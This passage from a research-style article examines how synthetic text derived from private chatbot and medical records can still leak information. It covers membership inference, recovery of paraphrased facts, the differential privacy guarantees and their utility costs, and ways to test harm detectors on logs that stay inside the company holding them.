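Publishing only the synthetic text is much safer than giving people access to the model, but the text still leaks information about the training records. A privacy check that measures how close the synthetic text is to real records would have found little of this leak, because little of it consists of copied passages. In one analysis of 50-word records, an average of 29.6 of a record's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text when the record had been in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it hadn't. Eight-word runs almost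 never appeared in either case.

These attacks were also easier than most real ones because the planted records appeared 12 or 16 times each, and the attacker had the exact text of the target and well-matched comparison data. Even with 16 repeats, an attacker who wrongly flagged only 1% of the absent records as present identified 4% to 10% of the planted ones. A partner who has seen one message on a shared phone would probably do worse than this attacker.

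The fine-tuned model memorised unusual records best, but they left the weakest traces in the synthetic text because the model was prompted for typical reviews and articles. This effect may not protect vulnerable users who write unusually. A developer of harm detectors would prompt for messages from people in crisis, so a message that is rare among all chats could closely match the prompt.

### Facts recovered from a retold story

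Someone can also learn private facts from a synthetic text that shares almost no wording with the original. Suppose a user writes, "lost my job at the bakery in march, drinking again, havent told Tom." A model might turn this into "Since being let go from the patisserie this spring, I have relapsed and am hiding it from my husband." A reader who already knows that the user lost a bakery job could recognize them and learn that they are drinking again.

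Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of leak in *A False Sense of Privacy*. Their attacker knows three paraphrased facts about a person and uses a search engine that matches by meaning to find the record that best fits those facts. A language model then checks how much of the person's original record this match reveals. The privacy score runs from 0, where everything is recoverable, to 1, where nothing is. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version that uses word overlap (ROUGE-L) for both steps.

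They used patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat.

| What happened to the records | Exam patients: by words | Exam patients: by meaning | Chats: by words | Chats: by meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Microsoft's Azure tool removed identifiers | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o removed private details and paraphrased | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
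| GPT-2, fine-tuned on the records, wrote new ones | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The top row is the best reason to distrust word overlap as a measure of privacy. The exam patients' records scored 0.71 out of 1 even though their text was unchanged, presumably because an attacker who matches words often picks the wrong record when the facts the attacker knows have been paraphrased.

Xin and colleagues emphasize that 74% of the information survived Azure's tool. Untouched records score only 85% on the same measure, so the tool removed very little. The third row matters most for real-seeded conversations, because many developers make them by rewriting a post. After GPT-4o had cleaned and paraphrased the chats, an attacker who knew three facts still found the right chat 74% of the time, compared with 97% for untouched chats.

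Results for newly generated text are mixed. For the exam patients, who are fictional, 48% of the information was recoverable, but GPT-2 could have guessed some of it because it was prompted with each patient's exam question and answer. For chats, GPT-2 had no such prompt, and 17% of the information was recoverable. Some of that is probably coincidence, since many people ask chatbots similar things.

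Relatives, partners and colleagues are the people most likely to know three facts about a user. They may also be the people who must not find out about the user's relapse or plan to leave a violent partner.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Failed attacks show only that those particular attacks failed. Differential privacy limits every possible attack at once by restricting how much any one record can change what a company releases. Let *M* be the whole process that turns private data into a release, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible releases *S*,

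Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means the release looks almost the same whether or not the record was included. The δ allows for a very small chance that this limit fails.

The usual way to give a language model this property is to change how it learns. In ordinary fine-tuning, the program calculates a gradient for each example, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the weights to predict that example better, and averages the gradients over a batch. Private fine-tuning first shrinks any gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*, then adds random noise:

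clipped gradient = *g* × min(1, *C* / length of *g*)

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

Clipping keeps any one example from moving the weights by more than *C*, and the noise hides a change of that size. The same guarantee covers any amount of text the company generates with the finished model.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let *S* be all the releases that would lead an attacker to say "this record was included". The chance of such a release when the record really was included is the attack's true positive rate, and the chance when it wasn't is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

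true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | no useful limit |

At ε = 8, the formula allows a true positive rate of up to 2,981%, which rules out nothing.

A weak formal guarantee can still come with good protection in practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated their test of planted details at ε = 8, the model reproduced none of the five, although with so few the true rate could still be as high as 45%. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports attacks on eight easily identified people in private synthetic tables of behavioural health data at ε = 10, which did little better than guessing. Xin and colleagues found that the privacy score for exam patients rose from 0.52 to 0.90 even at ε = 1,024,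 where the formal guarantee is meaningless. A company could reasonably be reassured by these results, but it can't promise users that a cleverer attack would fail.

The guarantee also doesn't cover data the model was trained on before the private fine-tuning began. If a forum post was in that earlier data, ε doesn't limit the chance that the model will repeat it. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem after finding signs, even at small values of ε, that synthetic text revealed which real records were used in fine-tuning. The tests targeted the most unusual records in each dataset, and the paper suggests that earlier exposure might explain why the leak exceeded the theoretical limit. That seems doubtful, because the researchers chose at random which records to include, long after the model's original training, so earlier exposure should not differ systematically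 between included and excluded records. Chance could also explain the result, since each test used only 100 synthetic datasets, few enough for an AUROC to differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 by chance. So could a programming error that broke the guarantee.

### One message or a whole history

The definition protects "one record", and whoever applies it decides what a record is. If it's a single message, the guarantee for a person who wrote *k* messages weakens to *k* × ε, because each message may add its own small change to the release. At ε = 1 per message, someone with five messages has an effective ε of 5. The formula then allows a true positive rate of up to 148%, which gives no protection because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

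Vulnerable users can write far more than that. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had about 20,600 messages each, including the chatbot's. A guarantee for each message would not have protected them, and one for each conversation would have protected them little more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, where the guarantee covers each hospital note but not each patient.

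To protect a whole person, a company has to treat everything they wrote as one record. To avoid adding enormous amounts of noise, it also has to limit how much each user contributes, for example by keeping at most 20 messages per person. Ponomareva and colleagues treat this limit as part of preparing the data. For relational harm, the limit is a serious drawback because it discards most of a long history.

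### What private text costs

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025) measured how useful text remains when it is generated with differential privacy. They used two methods to generate private versions of five datasets, trained three classifiers on each version, and tested them on real text.

One method was private fine-tuning. The other, AUG-PE, doesn't change the model's weights. It prompts a model for many candidate texts, matches each real record to the most similar candidate, and counts the matches for each candidate. It then adds noise to the counts, keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts, prompts the model for variations on them, and repeats the process.

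The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for the two datasets whose tasks are closest to harm detection. PsyTAR contains patients' online posts about the effects of psychiatric drugs. N2C2 contains hospital discharge summaries, and the classifiers were used to identify obesity and related illnesses in them.

| Training text | PsyTAR, fine-tuning | PsyTAR, AUG-PE | N2C2, fine-tuning | N2C2, AUG-PE |
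|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic, no privacy | 69.5 | 65.9 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 41.6 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 40.1 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 54.7 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic, ε = 0.5 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 |

Classifiers trained on the real text scored 80.7 on PsyTAR and 73.1 on N2C2. Always guessing the most common answer would score 41.8 and 53.2. On PsyTAR, private fine-tuning did no better than this baseline at any ε in the table, while AUG-PE kept much of its value until ε fell to 0.5. N2C2 has only 620 summaries, and they are long. The synthetic summaries made from it were nearly useless even without privacy noise, so adding noise could not make them much worse.

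Xin and colleagues found a similar loss of usefulness. At ε = 1,024, a model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly when it read patient descriptions that GPT-2 generated with differential privacy, and 44% when it read no description. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so descriptions from a newer one might lose less.

Wu and colleagues' method, Term2Note, does much better. It splits each hospital note into sections, extracts the medical terms, and has a privately trained model write each section from a list of terms. A second private step can scramble the terms before the model uses them. More than half of the real notes contained a term found in no other note, so an unscrambled list could identify a patient.

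The researchers trained classifiers to assign the notes to 20 groups of diagnoses and tested them on real notes. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common diagnoses dominate it, whereas macro F1 gives each group equal weight. In the private rows of the table, both the terms and the notes had the stated ε.

| Training text | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real notes | 57.0 | 30.8 |
| Term2Note, no privacy | 49.2 | 21.9 |
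| Term2Note, ε = 8 | 52.3 | 26.5 |
| Term2Note, ε = 5 | 54.8 | 29.0 |
| Term2Note, ε = 2 | 51.9 | 23.1 |

Wu and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to training on real notes, and at ε = 5 the scores are close. But every private version beat the version without privacy, even though adding noise shouldn't make training text better. The evaluation used only 204 real notes, about 40 at a time, so differences of a few points mean little. The classifier trained on real notes was also weak, which makes it easier to match.

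Physicians who compared pairs of notes much preferred Term2Note's to AUG-PE's. One physician who looked for clinical problems found none in 45% of the notes reviewed. The errors physicians found included omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, being described as an antibiotic. Such an error might not spoil a classifier's training, but Term2Note relies on standard sections, which chatbot conversations don't have.

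### Why unusual cases disappear

A harm detector most needs examples of crises that nobody thought to invent, and differential privacy is bound to remove many of them. Suppose that without the Ash user's chats, a synthetic collection would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing that code of shapes and colours. At ε = 1, including the chats can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ten users shared the code, the limit would rise to e^10 in a million, or about 2%. With fifteen, the limit would exceed 100%, so the guarantee would no longer restrict whether the code appears. A private generator can therefore learn a warning sign that many people share, but it can't reliably reproduce one that only a single person uses.

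In AUG-PE, this happens during voting. If 400 real messages vote for the candidate "I feel hopeless" and one votes for a candidate about a black triangle, noise of around ten votes barely changes the first count but hides the second. In private fine-tuning, 400 similar messages push the weights in the same direction and together outweigh the noise, which a single message can't do.

Clipping also makes unfamiliar language harder to learn. According to Sun and colleagues, text unlike anything the model has read requires large changes to its weights, which clipping reduces, and long texts force smaller batches, which leaves more noise per example. A months-long chat full of private slang has both problems.

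Private fine-tuning can produce text with less detail than real posts. In one real PsyTAR post, the writer complains of "Almost no libido at all" and calls the drug useless. For the same label, a model privately fine-tuned at ε = 0.5 generated "I have had a few side effects."

There is less direct evidence on rare classes. Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary private fine-tuning, without Term2Note's extra steps. Going from no privacy to ε = 8 lowered micro F1 by 8%, from 53.0 to 48.6, but lowered macro F1 by 36%, from 25.5 to 16.4, as expected if noise hurts rare diagnoses most. However, macro F1 recovered to 20.0 at the stricter ε = 2, and Term2Note showed no such pattern, so the small test set may explain part of the drop.

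A private synthetic collection could be reasonable data for training harm detectors to recognize common ways of expressing distress. It would be a poor test set because it would leave out many of the cases a detector is most likely to miss.

### Testing where the logs already are

A detector can be tested without releasing any conversations. A developer can train it on synthetic chats and send it to the company that holds the real ones. The company then runs it on its logs, has clinicians label a sample, and reports only how many at-risk users the detector caught and how many it missed.

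Protecting two numbers takes far less noise than protecting a collection of text. Suppose the clinicians identify 300 at-risk users, of whom the detector caught 240 and missed 60. Each person is in only one of the two counts, so adding or removing one person changes one count by one. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each count is enough for ε = 1, and that covers a person's whole history, however many messages they wrote. The noise would typically shift the measured sensitivity of 80% by about 0.4 percentage points, much less than the uncertainty of about 2.3 points from having only 300 cases. But each further test on the same users adds to the total ε, so a company couldn't score hundreds of detectors this way without adding more noise.

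Testing inside the company has other drawbacks. Clinicians still have to read the chats, so users' privacy depends on who those clinicians are and what the users agreed to. Outsiders also have to trust the result. A company could leave out awkward conversations or choose a flattering definition of "at risk", and outsiders couldn't detect either from a published sensitivity of 80%. The company could address this by letting an independent team draw the sample and check the labels on the company's own computers, then take away only the counts.

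This would give the developer a score but no new examples to learn from. The company could go further by training the detector on its logs and releasing the detector instead of the text. That also carries a privacy risk, because a trained model can reveal more about its training data than the text it writes does, as Meeus and colleagues' results show. The company would have to train the detector with differential privacy or keep it on its own servers.
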